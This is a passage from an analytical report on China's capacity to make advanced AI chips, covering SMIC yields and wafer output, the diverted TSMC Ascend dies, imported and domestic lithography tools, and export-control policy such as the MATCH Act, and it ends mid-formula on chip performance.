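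| Wccftech | 2025 | Ascend 910B | 30%, rising to 70% by 2027 | Morgan Stanley estimate | 0.18, falling to 0.05 |
| Tom's Hardware | Late 2025 | Cambricon's largest dies | About 20% | Bloomberg report | Die size unknown |

TSMC doesn't publish yields for its customers' chips either, but its conference slides from 2020 show roughly 0.1 defects per square centimeter for its 7nm process. At that rate, about 51 percent of 665-square-millimeter dies would work, compared with the 30 to 40 percent that most of these sources give for SMIC. SMIC's yields look poor partly because the dies are so large. Tsai and Li describe 60 percent as the industry standard and Huawei's goal. Reaching the 70 percent that Morgan Stanley forecasts would require about half of TSMC's defect rate, unless the forecast also counts dies that Huawei sells with faulty parts switched off.

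All of these figures are weak evidence. None comes with production data, and the two banks may have relied on the same contacts. It is also unclear whether the 40 percent yield for the 910C includes packaging losses. If it does, and 80 percent of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes, the die yield would be 50 percent. The Ascend figures for 2024 and 2025 are consistent with the acceleration case's prediction that practice will raise yields, but they come from different sources and may not measure the same thing.

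No one has published yields for N+3, the process used to make the Ascend 950. If its defect rate matched the one implied by the 30 to 40 percent yield estimates, 48 to 58 percent of the 950's smaller dies would work. N+3 is newer and needs more difficult patterning, so its early yields were probably lower.

Huawei's costs at TSMC suggest that the chip could be worth making even at the early yield figure of 20 percent, which Tom's Hardware doubted because production would then be "financially unreasonable". According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei paid TSMC about $500 million for wafers containing some 2.9 million Ascend dies, or about $170 per die. If SMIC's wafers cost twice as much and only 20 percent of the dies worked instead of 51 percent, a die would cost nearly $900. Morgan Stanley put the price of a 910B at 50,000 yuan, or about $7,000. That price also has to cover memory, packaging and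 development, but it is high enough to cover the cost of many defective dies. The more serious problem with low yield is that it uses up wafers other products need.

### How many advanced wafers SMIC starts

Dylan Patel, Kourabi and colleagues made the most detailed public forecast of SMIC's capacity in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (SemiAnalysis, September 2025). They expected SMIC to be able to start 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative.

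Newer reporting gives a much smaller number. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites sources who told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei in February that China as a whole was producing fewer than 20,000 such wafers, presumably per month. The goal was 100,000 within one to two years, and some of the sources mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030. The two estimates differ partly because one measures capacity and the other output, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than half, since SMIC says its factories are nearly full.

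Either way, advanced chips are a small part of SMIC's business. Its total capacity in the third quarter of 2025 was 1.02 million eight-inch wafers a month, according to *China's Top Contract Chipmaker Sees Strong Q3 Growth, Profits*. That equals about 450,000 of the larger wafers used for advanced chips, so the 7nm-class lines would be roughly 4 to 10 percent of the total. TSMC processes about 1.3 million wafers a month across all its nodes, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

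Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. That would take roughly 2.7 million working dies, allowing for a 20 percent loss in packaging. SMIC would need to start about 5,200 wafers a month at the lower estimate of 43 working dies per wafer, but only about 2,300 at the higher estimate of 96.

Huawei's phone chips take more wafers than its AI chips. If Huawei sold 40 million phones a year, each with a 140-square-millimeter chip, it would need roughly 8,500 to 11,300 wafers a month at the same two defect rates. Its phone and AI chips together would take between 11,000 and 17,000 wafers a month. That would nearly fill SMIC's lines on Nikkei's capacity figure but leave more than half of them free on SemiAnalysis's.

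Other designers seem to have trouble getting enough capacity on those lines. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, a DIGITIMES commentary from July, Liang and Li (2026) call SMIC's 7nm capacity a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than China's ability to design chips. Cambricon, which relies on SMIC's N+2 process, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026. Ahmad and Wagner name Alibaba's chip arm, T-Head, as another company that could benefit if advanced capacity spreads. A shortage doesn't show how large the supply is, but it fits Nikkei's figure better than a forecast in which SMIC has tens of thousands of wafers to spare.

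Patel and colleagues expected memory rather than SMIC to limit Ascend production from late 2025. That can be true for Huawei even if smaller designers are short of wafers, because SMIC can give Huawei priority. The government can also shift work away from SMIC. Xiaomi and Oppo still have phone chips made at TSMC, which keeps that demand away from SMIC, and Huawei could produce more AI chips by making fewer phones.

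SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity in 2026, according to The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*, which draws on the Financial Times. Doubling Nikkei's starting figure would give China at most 40,000 wafers a month, well below SemiAnalysis's forecast for SMIC alone.

### Hua Hong and the factories linked to Huawei

China's second-largest foundry group, Hua Hong, is preparing to make 7nm-class chips too. Its contract manufacturing arm, Huali, is developing the process with Huawei at a Shanghai plant that has so far made 22nm and 28nm chips, according to Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), a March Reuters report. Huali planned to reach an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. The blacklisted AI chip designer Biren was preparing a test chip on the production line.

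Reuters couldn't establish how Hua Hong developed the process so quickly. Ahmad and Wagner's explanation is that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government directed it to. A license can save years of development, but Huali still has to adjust hundreds of steps to its own machines, and a new line usually starts with more defects than an established one. A few thousand wafers a month at low yield would add little to China's supply of large AI dies at first.

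Ahmad and Wagner argue that sanctions against SMIC alone become less effective once other factories license its processes. The licensing suggests that Beijing puts total Chinese output ahead of SMIC's commercial interest, since few foundries would willingly give their best process to a domestic competitor.

Huawei has been building a separate network of factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that it was the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking machines in 2024, spending $7.3 billion, 27 percent more than in 2023. It had bought almost none in 2022. They believe that Huawei owns and runs several of these plants, and they cite reports that the network's output could exceed SMIC's by 2026.

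Public evidence of such output is scarce. In February 2026, TrendForce described one linked company, PengXinWei, as a base for Huawei's research and pilot production. Another, Dongguan Guangmao, was still aiming to make chips more advanced than 10nm. Pilot lines help engineers improve a process but don't produce chips by the million. In August, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still called SMIC China's only 7nm-class foundry.

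### What SMIC's record profits show

SMIC's revenue rose from $2.505 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $3.006 billion in the second, and its gross margin rose from 20.1 to 25.3 percent, according to AnySilicon. Second-quarter net profit was $479.2 million, up nearly 262 percent from a year earlier. SMIC's lines ran at 93.7 percent of capacity, and it told customers to expect higher prices. Revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $3.19 billion (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

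SMIC credits much of this growth to AI, but it may not have sold more AI accelerators. The company doesn't report revenue from 7nm-class chips separately. It divides sales by use, so readers can't tell which process it used to make the chips. In the second quarter, consumer electronics brought in 44 percent of sales and smartphones 17 percent, according to Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026).

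A Chinese foundry can profit from the AI boom without making advanced processors. To explain SMIC's strong third quarter, co-chief executive Zhao Haijun cited "AI-related" products, namely specialty memory, controllers and BCD chips, which manage electrical power. Data centers need these in large numbers, and foundries generally make them on older processes. Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) reports that Hua Hong also had record revenue in the second quarter and credited AI. Its 7nm line was still in preparation at the time.

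Low yields on a small advanced line haven't stopped SMIC as a whole from earning high profits, which can pay for more capacity. Chinese customers supplied 90.8 percent of its revenue in the third quarter, and Zhao expects a severe shortage of manufacturing capacity in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028. This evidence supports the acceleration case's claim that Chinese foundries now have eager domestic customers, but it is little help in estimating how many Ascend dies those foundries can make.

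### The Ascend dies that TSMC made

Huawei's sales figures don't show SMIC's output either, because Huawei could also use its stock of illicit TSMC dies. The orders reached TSMC through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer allied with the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain. The die Sophgo ordered matched Huawei's Ascend design. After TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in a Huawei accelerator in 2024, TSMC stopped the shipments and began an internal investigation.

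American officials told CSIS that the number of dies was more than two million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated nearly three million, the South China Morning Post reported, and Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million. TSMC faced a possible fine of over $1 billion, because the rules allow penalties of up to twice the value of the illegal sales. It has since warned investors that it can't guarantee its chips won't reach banned customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China*.

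The stock may have been large enough to supply all of Huawei's AI chips for two years. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 two-die 910Cs. The 2025 chips needed about 1.46 million dies. Even if half of the 2024 chips had two dies and a fifth of all packages failed, the two years' chips would have used about 2.8 million dies. The higher estimate of the stock would cover that without any dies from SMIC, if nearly all the dies in the stock worked.

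Teardowns of Huawei's chips are consistent with this. According to SemiAnalysis, the US government, TechInsights and others had examined Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs by April 2025, and every one contained TSMC dies. That October, TechInsights reported finding TSMC dies in several more 910Cs, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). These samples were small, and Huawei probably used its older dies first, so they don't prove that SMIC made no dies. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs, but that many would go unused because of a memory shortage.

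SMIC would need about 120,000 wafers, or 10,000 a month for a year, to make 2.9 million such dies at a 30 percent yield. By Nikkei's estimate, that many wafers would be at least half of China's advanced output. The diverted dies therefore gave SMIC time to improve its process while Huawei kept supplying its customers.

The Ascend 950 is a much better test of Chinese manufacturing than the 910C, because Huawei can't use its old TSMC dies in it. Those dies have a different design and size, and the 950 is made on SMIC's N+3 process, which TSMC never used. If Huawei ships about 1.07 million 950s in 2026, as Epoch AI estimates, Chinese factories will have made more than two million working logic dies for them. The 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expects in the same year are much weaker evidence of Chinese output, since some may still contain dies from Taiwan.

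## How far the factories depend on foreign machines and design software

SMIC makes the Ascend 950's logic dies in China, but it prints them with Dutch scanners and processes them on many American and Japanese machines. Foreign suppliers still sell a lot of equipment to Chinese factories because most machines for older processes remain legal to export. From 2020 to 2025, China imported more than $42 billion of chipmaking machines from Japan and $35 billion from the Netherlands, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* reports that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the largest American toolmakers, together received $19 billion in revenue from China in their 2025 fiscal years. Only about $2 billion of tools went directly from the United States to China. Much of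 the rest came from plants in Singapore and Malaysia.

### Which machines China can make

Estimates of the share of equipment that Chinese chip factories bought from Chinese suppliers in 2025 range from 21 to 35 percent. The lowest comes from the brokerage Bernstein, whose *China Semicap* (Lin and Rasgon, 2026) puts the 2024 share at 16 percent. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives 23.2 percent for 2025, up from 8 percent in 2021, and forecasts 39 percent for 2030. The highest comes from China's semiconductor industry association, as reported in Bits&Chips' *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*. The association had a reason to report a high figure, because the government's target for the year was 30 percent.

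The share varies much more between types of machine. The lower estimates in this table come from Yole Group, a French market research firm, and the higher ones from the Chinese association. The table lists only the best-known suppliers.

| Type of machine | Foreign leaders | Chinese suppliers | Lower estimate, 2025 | Higher estimate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, Nikon, Canon | SMEE, Yuliangsheng, Aishengna | under 5% | 18% |
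| Etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | AMEC, Naura | over 30% | over 40% |
| Deposition (lays down films) | Applied Materials, Lam Research | Naura, Piotech | over 30% | over 40% |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA | Skyverse, SiCarrier | about 12% | 25% |
| Ion implantation (shoots charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts) | Applied Materials, Axcelis | Kingstone, CETC | about 12% | none given |

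A factory needs every type of machine, so the lowest row is a better measure of its dependence than the average. The lower lithography figure also looks more accurate. State-affiliated buyers placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, according to Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), but the orders were worth only about 850 million yuan ($120 million). The average order, 2 million yuan, would buy parts or a very simple machine. An ASML immersion scanner costs nearly $90 million.

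Chinese suppliers are strongest in etching and deposition, and multi-patterning helps them because it shifts work from the scanner to those machines. AMEC had more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines by the end of June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). Bits&Chips reports that TSMC has begun validating AMEC's 5nm etching machines, and that Naura makes over 60 percent of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28nm lines. Chinese machines have reached the lines that matter for AI chips more recently. In December 2025, Reuters' sources said that Naura had deployed etching machines at 14nm and was only testing them on SMIC's 7nm line.

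Rankings can exaggerate this progress. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) places Naura fifth among the world's toolmakers in 2025, behind ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. That puts Naura ahead of KLA, which reported revenue of about $12 billion for its fiscal 2025, although brokers expected Naura's revenue to be at most 52 billion yuan, about $7.5 billion.

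China's weakness in inspection equipment, KLA's specialty, is a bigger problem than the equipment's share of spending suggests. SMIC prints fine lines without EUV, which adds steps where errors can build up, and engineers have to find those errors before they can raise the yield. Lin and Rasgon found that inspection and doping, the category that includes ion implantation, were among the fastest-growing areas for Chinese suppliers in 2025. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker with close ties to Huawei, showed about 30 machines in March 2025, including measuring equipment. American Affairs describes two groups of Chinese toolmakers, one led by Huawei and one made up of older firms, that compete for money and influence.

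### ASML's older scanners

"DUV" covers several generations of machine. SemiAnalysis traces them from Nikon's first model in 1988, which could print features of about 500 nanometers, to the immersion scanners now used for advanced chips. Only ASML and Nikon make immersion scanners fit for mass production, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *ArF immersion scanners*, and ASML had 98.7 percent of that market in 2024.

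The important model for China is ASML's NXT:1980Di, an immersion scanner from 2015. It uses the same 193-nanometer light as ASML's newest immersion scanners, and its lens collects light over the same range of angles, so it can print equally fine lines in one exposure. The newer machines are faster and align successive exposures more accurately. A factory with the older model therefore pays more per wafer and loses more dies, but it can still make 7nm-class chips. TSMC showed this in 2018, when it began 7nm production without EUV.

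China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* attributes China's 7nm chips to this stockpile rather than to Chinese advances in lithography. Memory makers and factories for older chips also need many of these machines, so SMIC's advanced lines have only some of them.

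A rough calculation shows how far the stock could go. If a scanner makes *p* exposures an hour and each wafer needs *E* immersion exposures, one scanner can support

*W* = 720 × *p* / *E*

wafers a month, since a month has about 720 hours. ASML rates the 1980Di at 275 wafers an hour. Suppose that it averages half of that, about 140, after stoppages, and that a 7nm-class wafer needs 40 immersion exposures. Then *W* is about 2,500. The 20,000 advanced wafers a month that Nikkei's sources gave as China's output would occupy only eight scanners, and the goal of 100,000 would need 40. The more distant goal of 500,000 would need 200, more than China imported in those four years.

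The number of exposures is an assumption, but even if it were twice as high, China would have enough scanners for the 100,000 goal if Beijing moved some from other work. A ban on new scanners alone might therefore take years to limit advanced output, while losing the use of the old ones would limit it much sooner.

Servicing matters because a scanner's laser, lenses and wafer stages drift or wear, and without recalibration and new parts the machine loses accuracy before it stops altogether. Chinese factories have prepared for a cutoff by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the gray market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. After the controls stopped Lam Research from servicing some of its etching equipment, the Chinese toolmaker Naura developed replacements for the worn chucks that hold the wafer, Reuters reported, though a chuck is much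 simpler than a scanner lens.

### China's own DUV scanners

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, or SMEE, has been trying to build a Chinese DUV scanner since 2002. It had brief success in the early 2010s with a machine that used 248-nanometer light, then dropped it for lack of interest. Its 90nm-class scanner, first prototyped in 2011, has had negligible sales. In late 2023 a shareholder announced in a post that soon disappeared that SMEE had built a 28nm-class machine. TrendForce (2026) reported in February that SMEE's 28nm-class immersion scanner had reached the verification stage.

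SMEE says it now sources more than 90 percent of the key components in its factory scanners from Chinese suppliers, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). But that share is a poor measure of independence if the remaining components include the lens or the laser.

Yuliangsheng, a younger company that belongs to SiCarrier, has moved faster. SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner by September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's largest chipmaker testing first homegrown immersion DUV litho tool*, which drew on the Financial Times. The Financial Times compared the machine to one ASML released in 2008.

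In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed firm in Shanghai had started making immersion scanners. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), identified the firm as Shanghai Aishengna, which had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and twenty in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

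"Mass production" overstates an output of five machines, when ASML deploys about 130 immersion scanners in a typical year. Reuters' source said that Aishengna's machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. Nobody has published their speed or alignment accuracy. Many critical components still come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware attributes the low output in 2026 to delays at suppliers. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase told clients that making a handful of working machines differs from making machines that stay fast, accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers.

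Forecasts of when China will have its own deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines differ by up to a decade, partly because they are for different milestones. The bank UBS expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion scanners in two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. The AI Futures Project expects large-scale commercial use at 7nm in the mid-2030s.

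The AI Futures Project forecasts the progress of Chinese machines by comparing it with ASML's history. It judges that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype was about as good as ASML's 2007 machines. ASML took eight years to get from those to the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC began making 7nm chips three years after that. At the same pace, China would reach that stage between 2033 and 2036. A second method, which compares how long each industry has been working on DUV, gives 2032 to 2038. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, used the latest of these dates, 2038, in his headline.

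The forecast predates the news about Aishengna, but five machines for testing don't invalidate it, since Yuliangsheng was already aiming for mass production in 2027. A better objection is that China can learn from ASML's work, because it knows which designs succeeded, can take imported scanners apart, and has hired people who built them. But ASML developed its machines with experienced suppliers, such as the German lens maker Zeiss, and with the world's best chipmakers as test customers, and China has few equivalents of either.

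### The EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built it by reverse engineering. Huawei coordinates the wider project, which involves thousands of engineers. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The prototype had produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

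The prototype also contains foreign parts. The team salvaged some from old ASML machines, bought others second-hand through intermediaries, and used restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The prototype's greatest weakness was its optics, which Zeiss supplies to ASML.

Several steps separate such a prototype from volume production:

1. The light source has to be powerful and steady, without contaminating the mirrors around it.
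2. The mirrors have to project a sharp pattern onto a wafer, and the machine has to align each layer with the last.
3. The factory needs masks, inspection machines and light-sensitive coatings that work with EUV light.
4. A chipmaker has to run thousands of wafers through the machine, find the faults and help the toolmaker fix them.
5. The toolmaker has to build many copies, which requires a reliable supplier for every part. ASML's machine has more than 100,000 components from about 5,100 suppliers.

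China is still working on the first step, producing the EUV light. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao showed a 15-watt light source that it claims has 90 percent Chinese content. The source is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). A group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, while the light sources in ASML's production machines produce about 600 watts.

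An EUV machine needs a powerful light source because its mirrors absorb so much of the light. Even a very good mirror reflects only about 70 percent, so less than 3 percent (0.7¹⁰) is left after ten reflections. If the coating needs 30 millijoules per square centimeter, a 300-millimeter wafer needs about 21 joules. A 15-watt source delivers roughly 0.42 watts to the wafer and takes 50 seconds to expose it, while a 600-watt source takes a little over one second. These times assume ideal conditions, and worse mirrors would lengthen them.

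No credible reports of a working chip from the Shenzhen machine have appeared since Reuters described it. After a round of Chinese announcements in October, Jo (2026) concluded that China was still far behind ASML in EUV. UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade, and the AI Futures Project's estimates of large-scale commercial use run from 2037 to 2044. A first chip in 2030 would be compatible with those dates, because commercial use can come many years after a prototype. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but its customers sold no EUV chips until 2019.

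### The rule on domestic machines

A former Naura employee told Reuters that Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC preferred U.S. equipment until export restrictions left them no choice but to use domestic machines.

Chinese officials now tell companies seeking approval for new capacity that at least half of the equipment must be Chinese, Reuters reported in December 2025, citing three people familiar with the matter. The government hasn't published the rule. Companies have to prove compliance through their purchasing tenders, and officials usually reject applications that fall short. They relax the requirement for advanced production lines, because Chinese machines aren't fully available for them. According to TrendForce, Beijing wants the share of Chinese equipment used for older processes to reach 70 percent by 2027.

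The rule covers machines that Chinese factories could still buy abroad, so not all of the recent growth in domestic share comes from American controls. The rule is also less strict for the production lines that the controls affect most. A factory that makes 28nm chips can fill half its order with Chinese furnaces, cleaning equipment and etchers, and still buy every scanner from ASML. So domestic purchases could rise substantially without making SMIC's 7nm lines any less dependent on foreign machines.

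Chinese toolmakers gain customers and test results from the rule, though not necessarily profits. Their revenues reached records in 2025, but Tom's Hardware reports that price competition cut gross margins at every major toolmaker.

### Photoresist and other materials

Chinese scanners would still need imported photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that records the pattern. Japanese firms such as JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu dominate the advanced types. According to Tom's Hardware's *China developing critical chipmaking supply chains*, Chinese firms hold about 20 percent of their home market for the oldest types, under 5 percent for types used with 248-nanometer light, and under 1 percent for the 193-nanometer type that SMIC's finest layers require.

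Nata, one of the first Chinese companies to develop a 193-nanometer photoresist, earned just over 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) from it in 2024, according to China Daily's *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency*. Chinese chipmakers told the newspaper of significant progress since then. Switching photoresists is risky for a factory, even when the new one is chemically close to the old one, because engineers have to readjust the exposure and etching steps. Most photoresists keep for only about six months to a year, so China can't stockpile them as it stockpiled scanners. Japan could do serious damage by withholding photoresist, but it would lose a large customer.

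In March 2026, senior figures in China's chip industry named silicon wafers and design software as other weak points, according to *China's chip push reveals uncomfortable truth* (2026). They included a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of Naura, the memory maker YMTC and the design software firm Empyrean. Tom's Hardware quotes them describing China's toolmakers as "small, fragmented, and weak".

### Design software

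In late May 2025, the U.S. Commerce Department told the three main foreign suppliers of chip design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, that they needed licenses to sell to China, where they had more than 70 percent of the market. It withdrew the requirement in early July as part of a trade truce in which China eased its restrictions on rare earth exports.

A cutoff of about five weeks couldn't do much harm, since designers could keep using the software they had already installed. A long one would be more serious, because designers need updates whenever a foundry changes its process and the supplier's help when a large design fails its checks. A separate American control from 2022 covers software for the newest type of transistor, which SMIC doesn't yet make.

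Huawei has been cut off for longer, because the sanctions of 2019 and 2020 ended its legal access to new American design software. In March 2023 it said it had developed tools with Chinese partners for chips at 14nm and above, and would finish testing them that year. Five months later it released the Kirin 9000S, made on a 7nm-class process, which is below the 14nm limit Huawei had given for those tools.

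It isn't publicly known how Huawei closed that gap. It may have improved the Chinese tools faster than it said, kept using American versions it bought before the ban, or used unlicensed copies. Taking a chip apart doesn't reveal what software its designers used. The Kirin chips show that Huawei can design for SMIC's best processes without normal access to American suppliers, but not that a smaller company could do the same with Chinese software alone. Empyrean is strongest in tools for analog chips and display panels, and doesn't offer a complete set for advanced digital chips.

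Design software is probably a weaker constraint than lithography. Engineers can copy it, run old versions and write missing parts themselves, and Huawei has gone without new licenses for six years.

### The MATCH Act, and whether tighter controls would work

Members of both houses of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close gaps in the machine controls. According to Tom's Hardware, the bill would ban selling immersion DUV scanners to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, and servicing the ones they already have. The Netherlands and Japan would get 150 days to adopt matching rules. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk.

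The bill isn't law. Its supporters attached it to the annual defense bill, but Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, has said it is too broad and may have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (December 8, 2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington that week to argue against it. His government had already called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026).

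Supporters of the bill argue that the present controls apply only to particular companies and factories, so the machines can still go to others. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that Chinese firms were buying large numbers of advanced DUV scanners that the rules ban only for certain buyers, and that substitute companies could buy American machines before Washington restricted those companies too. Since China has no production-ready scanner of its own, supporters expect a complete ban to stop it from expanding advanced production.

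Opponents of a ban can argue that controls on other machines pushed China to build its own. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts the domestic share of equipment at only 10 to 15 percent before the controls, while the association's figure for 2025 is 35 percent. A ban would also cut the revenue that foreign toolmakers now spend on research. ASML's dependence on China is already falling, from 41 percent of its system sales in 2024 to 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026, which makes a ban less costly for the company but also gives the Netherlands less to bargain with.

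The history of etching is a poor guide to scanners, though. Naura and AMEC already had usable etching machines when the controls gave them customers. Aishengna is still testing its first scanners, so more demand can't help it much until the machines work.

Invented numbers help to show what the outcome depends on. Suppose the banned companies start with 100 ASML scanners and lose a fixed share of them each year without servicing. Aishengna supplies 20 machines a year, each half as productive as one of ASML's. The table gives the remaining capacity, in ASML scanners:

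| Assumptions | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% lost a year, no usable Chinese scanners | 85 | 61 | 44 |
| 15% lost a year, 20 Chinese scanners a year | 95 | 91 | 94 |
| 30% lost a year, 20 Chinese scanners a year | 80 | 64 | 67 |

Capacity stays below its starting level for five years in every row, as the bill's supporters hope. But in the second row, Chinese scanners do more than half of the work by the fifth year, and after that a foreign ban would have little effect. The bill could halt expansion for several years and also give China a lithography industry sooner than it would otherwise have one.

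Whether a ban on ASML's machines would do more to hold back SMIC or to help Aishengna depends mainly on whether the Chinese scanners work in a factory. Tom's Hardware suggests watching for production wafers with published speed and yield, deliveries close to the 20 machines planned for 2027, and a first wafer from the EUV prototype. The production wafers would be the strongest evidence, provided the scanners were printing the finest layers of 7nm-class chips and not easier ones. If SMIC is selling chips made this way in volume by 2028, a ban would mostly lead it to replace ASML's machines with Aishengna's. If the Chinese scanners are still in testing then, Washington and its allies could hold SMIC's advanced capacity near its existing level for years, as long as they stopped servicing as well as sales.

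## How Chinese AI chips perform in working systems

Huawei tries to make up for its chips' lower speed by linking hundreds or thousands of them into one system. There is good evidence that such systems can handle inference (running a finished model), but much weaker evidence that they can train a leading model.

### Single chips

Chipmakers state arithmetic speed in petaflops, or thousands of trillions of operations per second. The figure depends on how many bits each number uses. Almost all AI work can use 16-bit numbers (FP16 or BF16). An 8-bit number (FP8) is less precise but takes half the space, and most chips process it twice as fast. A 4-bit number (FP4) can have only sixteen values, so formats such as MXFP4 limit the error by storing a shared scaling factor with each small block of numbers. Developers train models mostly in 16-bit and 8-bit formats and use 4-bit numbers mainly for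 inference.

Chipmakers often advertise speeds that are roughly doubled by assuming the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The speeds below are in petaflops and don't include this doubling.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.8 | — | — | 3.2 TB/s | — |
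| Ascend 950PR | 0.49 | 0.92 | 1.8 | 1.6 TB/s | under 600 W |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.55 | 1.03 | 2.0 | 4.0 TB/s | — |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | — | 4.0 TB/s | 400 W |
| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | — | 3.35 TB/s | 700 W |
| Nvidia H200 | 0.99 | 1.98 | — | 4.8 TB/s | 700 W |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 8.0 TB/s | 1,100–1,400 W |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4.0 | 17.5 | 35 | 22 TB/s | roughly 1,800–2,300 W |

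A dash means the chip has no built-in support for the format or no reliable public figure for its power. The 910C's speed comes from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. *Ascend to Science* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure, 0.38 petaflops for each of the chip's two dies. The 950PR's power figure is for the Atlas 350, a card with a slower version of the chip. That card does about 1.3 petaflops of 8-bit arithmetic per kilowatt, less than half as much as the H100.

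Epoch AI notes that the 950DT, Huawei's best chip, has only about half the H100's 8-bit speed, four years after the H100 began shipping. Epoch AI puts the B300 at 6.75 times the speed of the Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, which the B300 does exceptionally fast. At 8 or 16 bits, the better guide for training, the B300 is a little over four times as fast as the 950DT. The 950DT is slower than the older 910C at 16 bits, so developers have to use shorter formats to benefit from the new chip.

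Huawei's own comparisons need similar care. The company claims that its Atlas 350 is 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) reports this claim alongside the Atlas 350's 4-bit speed, but the H20 has no 4-bit mode, and the ratio matches the two products' 16-bit speeds (0.425 / 0.148 ≈ 2.87). The H20 also has about 2.9 times the Atlas 350's memory bandwidth.

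Which of these advantages matters more depends on the task. A chip's speed can't exceed

speed = min(*P*, *B* × *I*),

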